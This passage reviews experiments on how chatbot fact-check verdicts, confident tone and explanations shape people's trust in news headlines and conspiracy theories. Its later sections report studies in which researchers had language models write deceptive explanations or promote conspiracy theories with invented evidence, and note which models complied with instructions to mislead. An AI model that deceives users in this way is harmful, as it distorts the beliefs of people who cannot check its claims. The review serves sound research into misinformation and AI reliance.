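Confidence can also reduce credibility. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that an error damages a witness's credibility more when the witness was confident about it. After a mistake, the less confident witness may even seem more credible. *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun, 2008) argues that people treat confidence as a valid cue only until they learn how well it matches the witness's accuracy. After that, they judge the witness by this match, called calibration.

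In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested both ideas by asking participants to guess people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Participants then received an estimate from a fictional adviser and could revise their guess. Better guesses improved their chance of winning $100. Some advisers were right about all of the first five photographs and others were wrong about all five, and their stated confidence averaged either 95% or 30%.

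In the first study, 184 participants saw the correct weight after each of these photographs. They later rated their adviser's credibility on a five-point scale:

| Adviser | 95% confident on average | 30% confident on average |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Always wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence improved the reputation of accurate advisers and damaged that of inaccurate ones, but its effect on whether people followed the advice was less clear. Sah and colleagues measured persuasion as the distance a person moved divided by the distance between their first guess and the advice. Someone who guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 165 has moved 15 of 20 pounds, a score of 0.75. Accurate advisers scored 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54, but the adviser's confidence made no significant difference. Among advisers who had been wrong, there was no clear sign that people followed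 later advice from a confident one any less than from an unsure one.

The second study, with 377 participants, varied whether people could see the errors. Without feedback, confident advisers scored 0.93 and unsure ones 0.60, whether or not their advice was right. This condition is closest to the tone experiment, which also gave no feedback, and the gap between 95% and 30% resembles the gap between a plain answer and a hedged one. Neither study has an equivalent of the emphatic tone.

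A third group in the second study could exchange a lottery ticket for feedback. When the adviser was unsure, 53% did so at least once, compared with 35% when the adviser was confident. People were thus less likely to check confident advisers, who would have lost more credibility if they were shown to be wrong. Confident advisers were about twice as persuasive as unsure ones among people who never got feedback (0.83 and 0.42), but confidence made no difference among those who did. Because people chose whether to get feedback, the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

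### Do users ever see the errors?

Overconfidence can reduce users' trust in a chatbot only if they find out when it is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when users find out and when they don't. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with an LLM that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the LLM was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

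When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the LLM 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the LLM that had always been wrong (followed 48% of the time) was at least as persuasive as the one that had always been right (38%).

The questions were so hard that students in a trial run got only 47% of them right, no better than guessing between the two options. People therefore had little chance of catching the LLM's mistakes themselves. The results show that people may not notice even when an LLM is always wrong. Trust began high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Jones and colleagues did not vary how confident the LLM sounded, so their results don't show whether people lose more trust after a confident error than after a hesitant one.

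Fact-checking often resembles the version without feedback, because people ask a chatbot about claims they are unsure of and nobody tells them afterwards whether the answer was right. A confident answer may also discourage them from checking for themselves. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. One assumed that a very confident AI had already double-checked its answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Another said that a confident wrong answer would make them very angry and that they would probably stop using AI.

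In the same researchers' survey of 1,000 AI users in the United States, most said they checked chatbots' answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or looking at the sources. The researchers also ran an experiment with 5,151 people, who rated a chatbot's answer before and after learning whether it was correct. Labels and percentages showing the AI's confidence had a small effect on the first ratings, but this effect disappeared once people knew the truth. The weight-guessing advisers' confidence also mattered mainly while their accuracy was unknown.

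Without feedback, trust in the AI may even grow. In the tone experiment, people shifted toward the AI by about 0.15 points more with each trial, or roughly 3.5 points more on the last trial than on the first. This trust was warranted on factual claims, but nobody had told the participants so.

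## Wrong and inconclusive verdicts from chatbots with web search

The AI in the tone experiment was always right about factual claims, so it couldn't show how a confident mistake affects people. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported two studies in which 705 Americans questioned a live chatbot that was usually right but sometimes wrong. When it called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell by about one point on a five-point scale, slightly more than their trust in false headlines fell after a correct verdict. Inconclusive verdicts mostly lowered trust too, even though most of the headlines that received them were true.

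### Two chatbots with opposite politics

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and opened every reply with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". He and colleagues built two versions. One searched left-leaning outlets such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC and had instructions to reflect left-leaning principles. The other searched right-leaning outlets such as Breitbart and Fox News and had instructions to reflect right-leaning principles. Both had to cite one or two fact-checking sources, such as Snopes, whenever they could.

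Each participant rated eight recent political headlines, half of them true, from a pool of 132, then rated each headline again after asking a chatbot about it. The 412 people in study 1 used a left-leaning chatbot for four headlines and a right-leaning one for the other four, in random order. The 293 people in study 2 chose one of the two chatbots for all eight headlines. Most liberals (89%) and most conservatives (64%) chose the one closer to their own politics.

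The left-leaning chatbot judged 88% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the study and whether the headline was true, and the right-leaning one judged 80% to 91% correctly. But the false headlines came from fact-checking sites, and the chatbots were told to consult such sites, so they could often look up the answer. They would probably do worse on claims that nobody had checked yet.

### How far trust moved

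The table gives the average change in trust for each combination of headline and verdict.

| Headline and verdict | Study 1: change | Study 1: ratings (estimate) | Study 2: change | Study 2: ratings (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | 1,385 | +1.09 | 1,040 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | 140 | −1.02 | 50 |
| True, "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | 125 | +0.19 | 80 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | 1,450 | −0.85 | 1,065 |
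| False, called true | +0.45 | 130 | +0.27 | 75 |
| False, "Unverifiable" | −0.49 | 65 | −0.66 | 30 |

The paper itself gives these averages without the number of ratings behind them, but its significance tests allow an estimate. He and colleagues compared the ratings before and after with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap, *D*, between two cumulative distributions. With *n* ratings in each, the p-value is roughly:

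p ≈ 2 × e^(−*n* × *D*²)

For true headlines that the chatbots called false in study 1, *D* is 0.370 and p is 8.9 × 10⁻⁹, which implies that *n* is about 140. Each participant rated four true and four false headlines, so any ratings that didn't involve a right or wrong verdict must have involved an "Unverifiable" one.

Because most verdicts were correct, the chatbots did much more good than harm. The gap in trust between true and false headlines grew by about 1.3 points in study 1 and 1.7 in study 2, weighted by the number of ratings. DeVerna and colleagues had found no such benefit from ChatGPT. According to He and colleagues, the difference may come from their chatbots' web search and fact-checking instructions, their more recent headlines, and their use of live conversation instead of screenshots. Their chatbots also judged true headlines much more accurately than ChatGPT had in DeVerna's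 study, which could explain much of the difference.

A wrong "True" verdict was less persuasive than a correct one. It raised trust in false headlines by only 0.45 and 0.27 points, and the second figure is barely significant (p = 0.047). People may give up a belief more easily than they give up a doubt. Park, Park and colleagues (2021), in *The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking*, showed 11,145 young American adults one unproven rumour each and found such a difference. Compared with no label, a "Mostly False" label moved believers by 0.82 points on a five-point scale, while a "Mostly True" label moved disbelievers by 0.59.

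The figures for wrong and inconclusive verdicts probably come from only a few headlines. The chatbots were highly consistent when different people asked about the same headline, so their mistakes must be concentrated on particular headlines. In study 1, people rated each true headline about 25 times on average, so the 140 wrong "False" verdicts amount to five or six headlines if both chatbots got them wrong, or about 11 if only one did. The "Unverifiable" verdicts on false headlines in study 1 similarly amount to three to five headlines. He and colleagues got the same results from models that allowed for differences between headlines, but so few headlines may still be unrepresentative.

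### How a wrong "False" taints the truth

The drop of about one point after a wrong "False" verdict is another example of the tainted truth effect, which psychologists first studied in eyewitness memory. In a typical experiment, people witness an event and then read an accurate description of it. The researchers wrongly warn some of them that the description contains errors. Those people later recognise fewer of its details because they have begun to discount everything in it.

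A chatbot's mistake can have a similar effect on belief in news. Suppose a reader rates a true headline 4 out of 5 because it fits what they remember hearing. The chatbot then replies "False" and cites three sources. The reader can't easily tell that the chatbot is wrong, so they lower their rating to 3.

Following the verdict is sensible for someone who can't check it. In study 1, a reader who believed every "False" verdict would have been right about 91% of the time. Horne and Nevo (2025) make a similar argument about warning labels on news in *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*. In three experiments with 1,313 people, readers relied on the labels even when they were wrong. Horne and Nevo think people learn to follow labels because most of the ones they see are correct, and then keep following them when one is not.

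The chatbots' wrong verdicts also looked like their right ones, with the same one-word opening and kind of citations. The study by He and colleagues did not vary how sure the chatbots sounded, so it doesn't show whether a more tentative "False" would have done less damage.

### When a missing label looks like approval

Labels can also change what people think of claims that have none. This is the implied truth effect: when some falsehoods carry warnings, the others seem truer. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed that even a perfectly rational reader would draw this inference. In a simplified version of their model, a headline has a probability *p* of being true, and fact-checkers examine a share *c* of all headlines, label the false ones and make no errors. The probability that an unlabelled headline is true is then:

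*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*))

If half of all headlines are true, and fact-checkers examine half of all headlines and label only the false ones, an unlabeled headline has a 67% probability of being true, up from 50%. If they also label the true headlines they check, the probability goes back to 50%, because a missing label then means only that nobody has checked the headline.

Their first experiment, with 5,271 people, put "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, perceived accuracy fell by 0.032 for headlines with the warning and rose by 0.011 for those without it. The second experiment asked 1,568 people what they would share and used a bright red "FALSE" stamp:

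| What people saw | Would share a stamped false headline | Would share an unstamped false headline |
|---|---|---|
| No stamps | – | 29.8% |
| "FALSE" on most false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| The same, plus "TRUE" on most true headlines | 13.7% | 26.9% |

Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect and slightly reversed it. With only "FALSE" stamps, 38% of participants believed fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16% when both stamps were in use.

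The unintended rise was a third to a half as large as the intended drop for false headlines. If warnings reach fewer than about a quarter to a third of false headlines, they could therefore increase belief in false news overall. This is a concern for chatbots on social media, which check only the posts someone asks about. Participants in the study by He and colleagues got a verdict on every headline, so the data can't show whether people take the lack of a verdict as approval.

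### Why inconclusive verdicts had different effects

In the ChatGPT experiment, unsure answers raised belief in false headlines by about 9 percentage points. In both of He and colleagues' studies, however, an "unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in false headlines, by 0.49 and 0.66 points. Trust in true headlines fell by 0.63 points in one study and rose by 0.19 in the other. Not all of these changes were statistically significant.

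Wording is one likely reason for the conflict. "Unverifiable" means that the chatbot looked and could not confirm the story. ChatGPT's answers vaguely discussed how the story might be true, or what would follow if it were. Park and colleagues found that even small differences between short labels matter. "Lack of Evidence" lowered belief in a rumour by 0.21 points compared with no label, almost as much as "Mostly False" did. "Mixed Evidence" and "Divided Evidence" made no clear difference. The researchers attribute the difference between these labels to a dislike of missing information, which they distinguish from the risk of backing the wrong side when experts disagree.

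Readers may also judge an inconclusive verdict by comparing it with the other verdicts they see. ChatGPT gave many "highly unlikely" answers, so an unsure one may have looked like mild approval. In the study by He and colleagues, the chatbots called nearly half of the headlines true, so a reader who had just seen several "True" verdicts could reasonably doubt a headline that didn't get one. The stamp experiment fits this explanation, since people became less willing to share unstamped headlines once others carried a "TRUE" stamp.

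The two teams also measured different things, trust and belief. A person's trust could drop from 4 to 3 without changing their yes/no answer about belief. This could explain why an effect on trust doesn't show up in belief, but not why belief rose.

The rise in belief comes from only two satirical headlines, and the falls in trust come from perhaps a handful. Park and colleagues used ten rumours and far more people, and their result agrees with the falls in trust. The evidence therefore favours the view that explicitly saying evidence is missing makes people more doubtful. The effect of vague prose is less clear.

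By the estimates above, about 65% of the headlines that the chatbots called "Unverifiable" in study 1 were true, as were about 72% in study 2. Like ChatGPT, these chatbots had more trouble confirming true headlines than rejecting false ones. Readers who treated "Unverifiable" as a mild "False" therefore came to doubt true headlines more often than false ones.

### What the chatbots' politics changed

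People mostly noticed which way a chatbot leaned, but it made little difference to how far they followed it. He and colleagues measured the distance between each person's politics and where that person placed the chatbot, using seven-point scales, and calculated the person's distance from each headline in a similar way. For true headlines in study 1, each extra point of distance from the chatbot changed the shift in trust by:

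0.099 − 0.051 × (distance from the headline)

For a headline one point away from the reader's politics, each extra point of distance between the chatbot and the reader changes the gain in trust by +0.05, which is negligible. For a headline four points away, the change is −0.11, so a chatbot three points further from the reader would have raised trust by about 0.3 points less. A liberal is thus somewhat harder to convince that a headline favourable to Republicans is true if the chatbot also seems conservative. For such headlines, chatbots at a middling distance from the reader were the most effective, and chatbots that shared the reader's politics had no significant advantage.

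The chatbot's perceived politics had no detectable effect on how much trust in false headlines fell. In study 2, the headline's politics did have an effect, but the paper contradicts itself on the direction. According to the text, trust fell less for false headlines that suited the reader's politics, whereas the positive coefficient for distance (0.157) implies the opposite. The coefficient is easier to believe, because people already distrust headlines that go against their politics and have less trust to lose. Pennycook and colleagues likewise found that warnings affected belief in false headlines about twice as much when the headlines suited the reader's politics.

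He and colleagues suggest that people see AI as objective whatever its slant. But in an experiment with 216 people, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) found that human fact-checkers with known political leanings can correct false beliefs too (*Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*). A simpler explanation is that both chatbots usually gave the same correct verdict and drew on the same fact-checking sites. The studies tested slanted sources and language, and a chatbot whose verdicts favored one party might divide readers more. A chatbot with a well-known name, such as Grok, might also divide them more, but the chatbots in these studies had no such name.

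### Ratings without a control group

Some of the change in trust could come from being asked twice, since He and colleagues had no group that re-rated the headlines without a chatbot. Park and colleagues did have a group that re-rated a rumour without seeing a label, and its ratings moved toward the middle of the scale. Those who had believed a rumour believed it less, and those who had rejected it became less sure it was false.

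Such a drift toward the middle could make the chatbots' mistakes look more harmful than they were. People initially trusted true headlines more than false ones, so the drift would tend to lower trust in true headlines and raise it in false ones, just as wrong verdicts do. It would also make correct verdicts look less effective.

But drift alone is unlikely to explain the gaps between verdicts. For true headlines, the change after "True" was 1.89 points higher than after "False" in study 1 and 2.11 points higher in study 2. For false headlines, the differences were 1.23 and 1.12 points.

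But the verdicts were not randomly assigned to headlines. The true headlines that the chatbots called false may have had thin or conflicting coverage, and reading about that coverage could have lowered trust regardless of the verdict. Study 1 allows a fairer test, which the paper does not report. When the two chatbots disagreed about a headline, the verdict a person saw depended on the random order, so comparing those people would hold the headline constant.

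Some participants may also have changed their ratings to please the researchers. They had to consult a fact-checker about each headline and then answer the same question again, which made the purpose of the study fairly obvious. Adding a group that re-rated the headlines without a chatbot would not fully solve this problem, because that group would not feel the same pressure. A better check would be to ask about the headlines again days later, in a survey that didn't mention the chatbot.

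## False verdicts backed by persuasive explanations

In the study by He and colleagues, chatbots gave reasons and sources for every verdict, right or wrong, so we can't tell from it how much the reasons added to the harm. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared wrong labels with and without an explanation. The wrong label alone caused most of the harm, and adding a sentence or two of explanation increased it by about 25% to 35%.

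A model may give a false explanation because it made a mistake and then justified it, or because someone instructed it to mislead. Danry and colleagues produced their false explanations on purpose, while other researchers have studied models' own errors. Readers see only the text and often can't tell the two apart, but a remedy for one may not work for the other.

### Wrong labels with and without explanations

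Danry and colleagues had GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, complete the sentences "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for a set of news headlines. They checked the results and kept the better ones, which left 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was that the organisation had made no such announcement. The deceptive one was that the headline was true, and it described a national bus tour for a campaign named "Abortion Without Apology", with a stop in Raleigh.

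Each of the 589 American participants rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict and could then revise the rating. Participants were randomly assigned to see either labels alone (289 people) or labels with explanations (300 people). They learned only at the end that about half of the verdicts were wrong.

The paper reports regression coefficients, which add up to these average ratings:

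| What the AI showed | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct label and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

When the AI explained its wrong verdicts, people rated the false headlines higher than the true ones. But the false headlines still averaged below 3, the middle of the scale, so people leaned toward judging them false. The true headlines averaged below 3 even when the AI wrongly labeled them "False" without an explanation. This is another example of the tainted truth effect. As with the search-equipped chatbots, a wrong "False" did more harm than a wrong "True".

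The text of the paper makes the drop in belief in true headlines look larger than it was. The paper reports a change of −1.72 from wrong labels and a further −0.72 from explanations, but these figures are differences between the effects on true and false headlines. Wrong labels raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, so belief in true headlines fell by 1.01. Explanations lowered belief in true headlines by another 0.25.

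Explanations made no significant difference in a separate group of 610 people who judged trivia. Wrong labels alone already had a large effect, raising belief in false statements by 1.19 points and lowering belief in true ones by 1.38. Danry and colleagues suggest that people have less at stake in trivia and so need less persuading.

The trivia results may also be flawed. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, a preprint of the study (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), includes an example that treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange. If the researchers scored answers the same way, people who believed this "deceptive" explanation were marked wrong for being right.

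### Were the deceptive explanations more convincing than the honest ones?

According to the paper's title, deceptive explanations change beliefs more often than honest ones. On average, deceptive explanations moved ratings of false headlines by 0.68 points, compared with 0.39 for honest ones. For true headlines, the figures were 0.94 and 0.54.

Deceptive explanations had more room to change ratings in this comparison, because people already leaned towards the correct answer before they saw a verdict. Their initial ratings, worked out from the final ones, were about 2.0 for false headlines and 3.3 for true ones. A rating of 2.0 can rise by three points but fall by only one. For false headlines, honest explanations moved ratings roughly 40% of the distance available to them, and deceptive ones only 23%. For true headlines, the figures were about 40% for deceptive explanations and 30% for honest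 ones. The larger changes caused by deceptive explanations therefore don't show that their arguments were more convincing.

### When the explanation doesn't support the verdict

Danry and colleagues also judged whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that the verdict would have to be right if the explanation were true. One deceptive explanation for rejecting the true headline that Joe Biden had visited US troops in Poland was that he had never done so, which is false but valid. The bus tour explanation is invalid because Planned Parenthood could run a bus tour without holding an Abort-a-Palooza.

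For false headlines, ratings averaged 2.35 when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid and 2.58 when it was valid. The 2.35 is close to the 2.39 for a wrong label with no explanation, so an invalid explanation may leave the label's effect unchanged. For true headlines, validity made almost no difference.

I would be tempting to conclude that training in logic would protect people, as the researchers suggest, but the evidence is weak.

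According to the paper, this analysis covers only ratings made with an explanation, but its table lists all 11,780 ratings. Both averages are also below 2.64, the overall average for people who saw deceptive explanations of false headlines. They could not both be lower if the analysis had included only those people. The paper's counts also imply that only about 11 of the 28 headlines were false, so each average depends on a few texts.

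People who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test were no better protected than others. People who trusted AI more were more affected by wrong labels, but explanations did not widen that gap. People who said they knew a lot about a topic were more swayed by deceptive explanations of false headlines. But they rated their knowledge after rating the headline, so a detailed explanation may have made them feel well informed.

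Longer deceptive explanations lowered belief in true headlines less than shorter ones did, with the drop shrinking by about 0.03 points for each additional word. In the tone experiment, more detail had made answers more persuasive, but those answers were correct. A longer false explanation may give readers more to find fault with.

### ChatGPT's own mistakes

Two years earlier, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had tested explanations whose errors were unintentional. They used 200 claims that players of a game had written from Wikipedia articles to fool other players. A version of GPT-3.5 read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim, then gave a verdict and a short paragraph explaining it. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time.

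The researchers divided 80 people into five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims. One group saw only the claims. Another read the ten passages, as a stand-in for search results, and a third read ChatGPT's explanation. Overall accuracy was 59% with the claim alone, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. Reading an explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages.

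The averages hide what happened when ChatGPT was wrong:

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who read nothing. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and many said that the explanation looked convincing or that they knew nothing about the topic.

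For the last row, Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue that the claim was true and, separately, that it was false. People read both arguments without a verdict. This removed most of the harm from wrong explanations but also much of the benefit of right ones. By these figures, a single explanation gives higher overall accuracy than two opposing ones if the model is right more than 60% of the time, and higher accuracy than the passages if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. These thresholds treat all errors as equally bad, and they are rough because each group had 16 people.

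Two-sided arguments fail when the model invents facts for the wrong side. One false claim said that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but repeated that he was third when arguing for it. A reader who didn't know the ranking had no good way to choose. In other cases, ChatGPT couldn't sustain an argument for the wrong side and gave the same answer in both arguments, which helped readers.

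When people rejected a wrong single explanation, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said that a claim about where Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried was false, then gave details that confirmed it. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would leave readers with fewer clues. Showing the passages alongside the explanation did not significantly help, though *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people in the Warren experiment often used evidence to spot misleading explanations.

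Newer tests only partly agree. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used hard science and maths problems that participants could follow but not solve. Half of the model's answers were wrong. With no explanation, people accepted 61% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones. The figures were 75% and 58% with an explanation supporting the answer, and 68% and 47% with arguments for and against it. Each group had only 25 people, so the rise in accepted wrong answers from 53% to 58% could easily be chance.

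*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped people answer questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. When the AI was right, agreement with it rose from 62.5% to 89.2% once people saw its explanation. When it was wrong, the share of people who recovered from the error rose from 27.5% to 47.5%. A likely reason is that LSAT questions contain everything needed to answer them, so readers can check the explanation against the question. They can't check an explanation against a headline in the same way, because the headline doesn't contain the facts that would show the explanation to be false.

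### A model told to promote conspiracy theories

Those explanations were at most a few paragraphs long, and readers couldn't reply. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate deception in conversation. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an LLM. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory, and allowed it to invent evidence in every study except the third.

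Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Only people who started between 25 and 75 took part, which left room for their ratings to rise or fall. An automated check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

| Model | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
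| GPT-4o told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The first two rows show no significant difference between promoting a theory and debunking it, but large changes were more common after debunking. In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

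In the first study, people's trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the model misled them by promoting a theory, and by 0.37 after it debunked one. They also rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger, more informative and more collaborative than the debunking model's, though no less biased. People had picked theories they found partly believable, so the debunking model always challenged their views. A later passage that pools all four studies reports higher ratings for debunking, but this contradicts the study-level results and the paper's own discussion, so it may be an error.

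Corrections worked well. After an AI had promoted a theory to them, participants read that it might have used false information, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to about six points below where it had started. But the researchers measured belief immediately afterward, and the correction came with an admission that the AI had set out to mislead.

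Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information also helped. Only 5.9% of its checkable claims in favour of the theories were false, down from 22.8%, and the rise in belief shrank by about 60%. The smaller rise was partly due to the 15% of conversations in which the model did not really argue for the theory, often because the facts it presented led it to argue against it. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive as before. The researchers recruited these participants separately, and they were about 11 years younger on average than the previous group, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single randomised study.

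Accurate statements can mislead too. In the quarter of conversations where the claims were most accurate, standard GPT-4o still raised belief by 11.5 points. A model can mention a real secret programme, leave out why it ended and let the reader draw the wrong conclusion. Costello and colleagues call this paltering.

GPT-5.2 mostly refused to mislead even without such an instruction. When told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average. The other three newer models usually complied, and between 41% and 89% of their claims in favour of the theories were false.

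### What people would post

In the fourth study, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Five LLMs rated whether each post supported the theory.

After debunking, the share of people who would publicly post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Promotion had much less effect. The share who would post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, both just short of statistical significance, and did not clearly change with Gemini. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking changed what people would post about three times as much as promotion did. The ratio was 28 to 1 in the full sample, but that includes the many conversations in which GPT-5.2 argued against the side it was assigned.

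Costello and colleagues think people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can hurt their reputation. The number of people already willing to post in favour may also matter. Favourable posts could fall by 24 points only if at least 24% of people would have shared one beforehand, and those people could hardly become more willing. The result fits the ChatGPT headline experiment, in which wrong "false" verdicts reduced belief but not willingness to share. A small effect on posts therefore doesn't mean that a false verdict did little harm.

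### Does the truth have an advantage?

If false arguments are usually weaker, people should follow right verdicts more readily than wrong ones, and in the Si experiment they did. People who saw only the claim, not ChatGPT's verdict, agreed with that verdict 61% of the time when it was right and 51% when it was wrong. With the explanation, agreement rose to 87% for right verdicts and 65% for wrong ones, increases of 26 and 14 points. The LSAT results show a larger advantage for right verdicts.

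Costello and colleagues found that true claims had no consistent advantage over false ones in their effect on average belief, and Jones and colleagues found only a limited advantage. In their first experiment, an LLM that had been right four times moved people's confidence about 46 points toward a false fifth answer, compared with 45 points for all fifth answers, true and false. True answers were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already very confident in their own answer, and they had no advantage when the LLM stated an answer without discussing it.

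The most plausible interpretation is that true explanations have an advantage over false ones when readers can check them against solid knowledge or a passage of text, or can spot a contradiction in the explanation itself. People often ask for a fact-check because they can't do any of these. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this interpretation, but an experiment could test it by giving the same true and false explanations to people who have read the relevant facts and people who haven't.

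### From deliberate deception to honest mistakes

A given explanation should have the same effect if a chatbot writes it by mistake. Had the bus tour explanation been such a mistake, readers would have seen the same words and had the same reasons to believe them. Unintended errors often do come with bad explanations. *CANDY* (2025), a test of LLMs on Chinese misinformation, links 91.2% of wrong conclusions and 8.8% of right ones to flawed explanations. Because these figures add up to 100%, they may instead show how the flawed explanations divide between wrong and right conclusions. Under either reading, flawed explanations and wrong conclusions tend to occur together.

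The size of the effects carries over less well to a chatbot's unplanned errors. Danry and colleagues selected their deceptive explanations for quality, while a chatbot's errors include clumsy ones that readers can catch. Costello and colleagues told the models to argue as confident experts and to keep going if the conversation drifted, but a chatbot that has made a mistake may back down when a user objects. Chatbots should also make errors less often than the 50% rate in the headline experiment, though a lower rate does not protect a person who receives a false verdict.

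Corrections should also work after unintentional mistakes, but someone has to notice the mistake first. In the conspiracy studies, the researchers knew which conversations were misleading and corrected every one, but chatbot users rarely get such corrections.

The instruction to use only accurate information is the least likely to carry over. It worked because GPT-4o could identify many of the false claims it would otherwise have made. A model that misclassifies a true headline as false will follow the same instruction by arguing, as accurately as it can, that the headline is false.

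## Grok and Perplexity answering fact-check requests on X

On X, users choose which claims to check, whereas in the experiments so far researchers chose both the claims and the chatbot's instructions. Anyone can tag Grok's or Perplexity's account under a post and ask "is this true?", and the answer appears in the thread for others to read. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 such requests in English between February and September 2025. The two bots gave the same rating to about half of the posts both had checked, and opposite ratings to about one in seven. In a survey experiment by the same researchers, the bots' answers changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies, but responses split by party when people knew an answer came from Grok.

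### Who asks the bots

Fact-check requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and Perplexity on X, which implies about 22 million interactions in total. Most of the requests were about politics, economics and current events. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, "is this true" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X, with 447,083 posts.

The total number of requests depends on the version of the paper. Indicator reported almost 1.4 million in January 2026, while Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite 1,555,275 from a revision that September. Some requests are jokes or jabs at the person who posted. Renault and colleagues excluded about 5% of answers as humorous, but an LLM that Wack and Warren used to classify a later sample labeled 24.4% of the queries as rhetorical or containing no question.

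Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok in all languages from March to May 2025 and classified 17.8% as requests to verify something. Grok's replies typically reached small audiences. Most of the users (76.8%) called on Grok only once, so they had little chance to learn how reliable it is.

Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity, according to Rand's summary of the study. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate. Earlier work found the same pattern among professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters. Because users chose which posts to question, the ratings don't describe everything either party posts.

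### What Grok answers

Wack and Warren collected a tenth of the queries from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true" or "factcheck this". Of the 24,439 posts for which they had an answer, Grok rated 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and gave no verdict on the remaining 2.1%.

An LLM also did this coding, and two people checked 100 of the replies. When a person and the LLM both coded a reply as true or false, they agreed at least 96% of the time. They disagreed mainly about which replies were mixed, a label the LLM used more often than either person did, so the 20.0% is probably a little high. These figures don't show how sure Grok sounded, because replies that called a claim "likely true" or "definitely true" would both have counted as true.

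Grok's mixed verdicts, like the inconclusive verdicts in earlier experiments, seem to have gone mostly to accurate posts. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model with web search judge a sample of the same posts. It could resolve 167 of the posts that had received a mixed verdict from Grok, and it rated 100 of them accurate, though this count depends on another AI's judgment.

Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence. The chatbots in the study by He and colleagues had to cite at least three sources every time, so their effects on trust may not carry over to a typical Grok reply.

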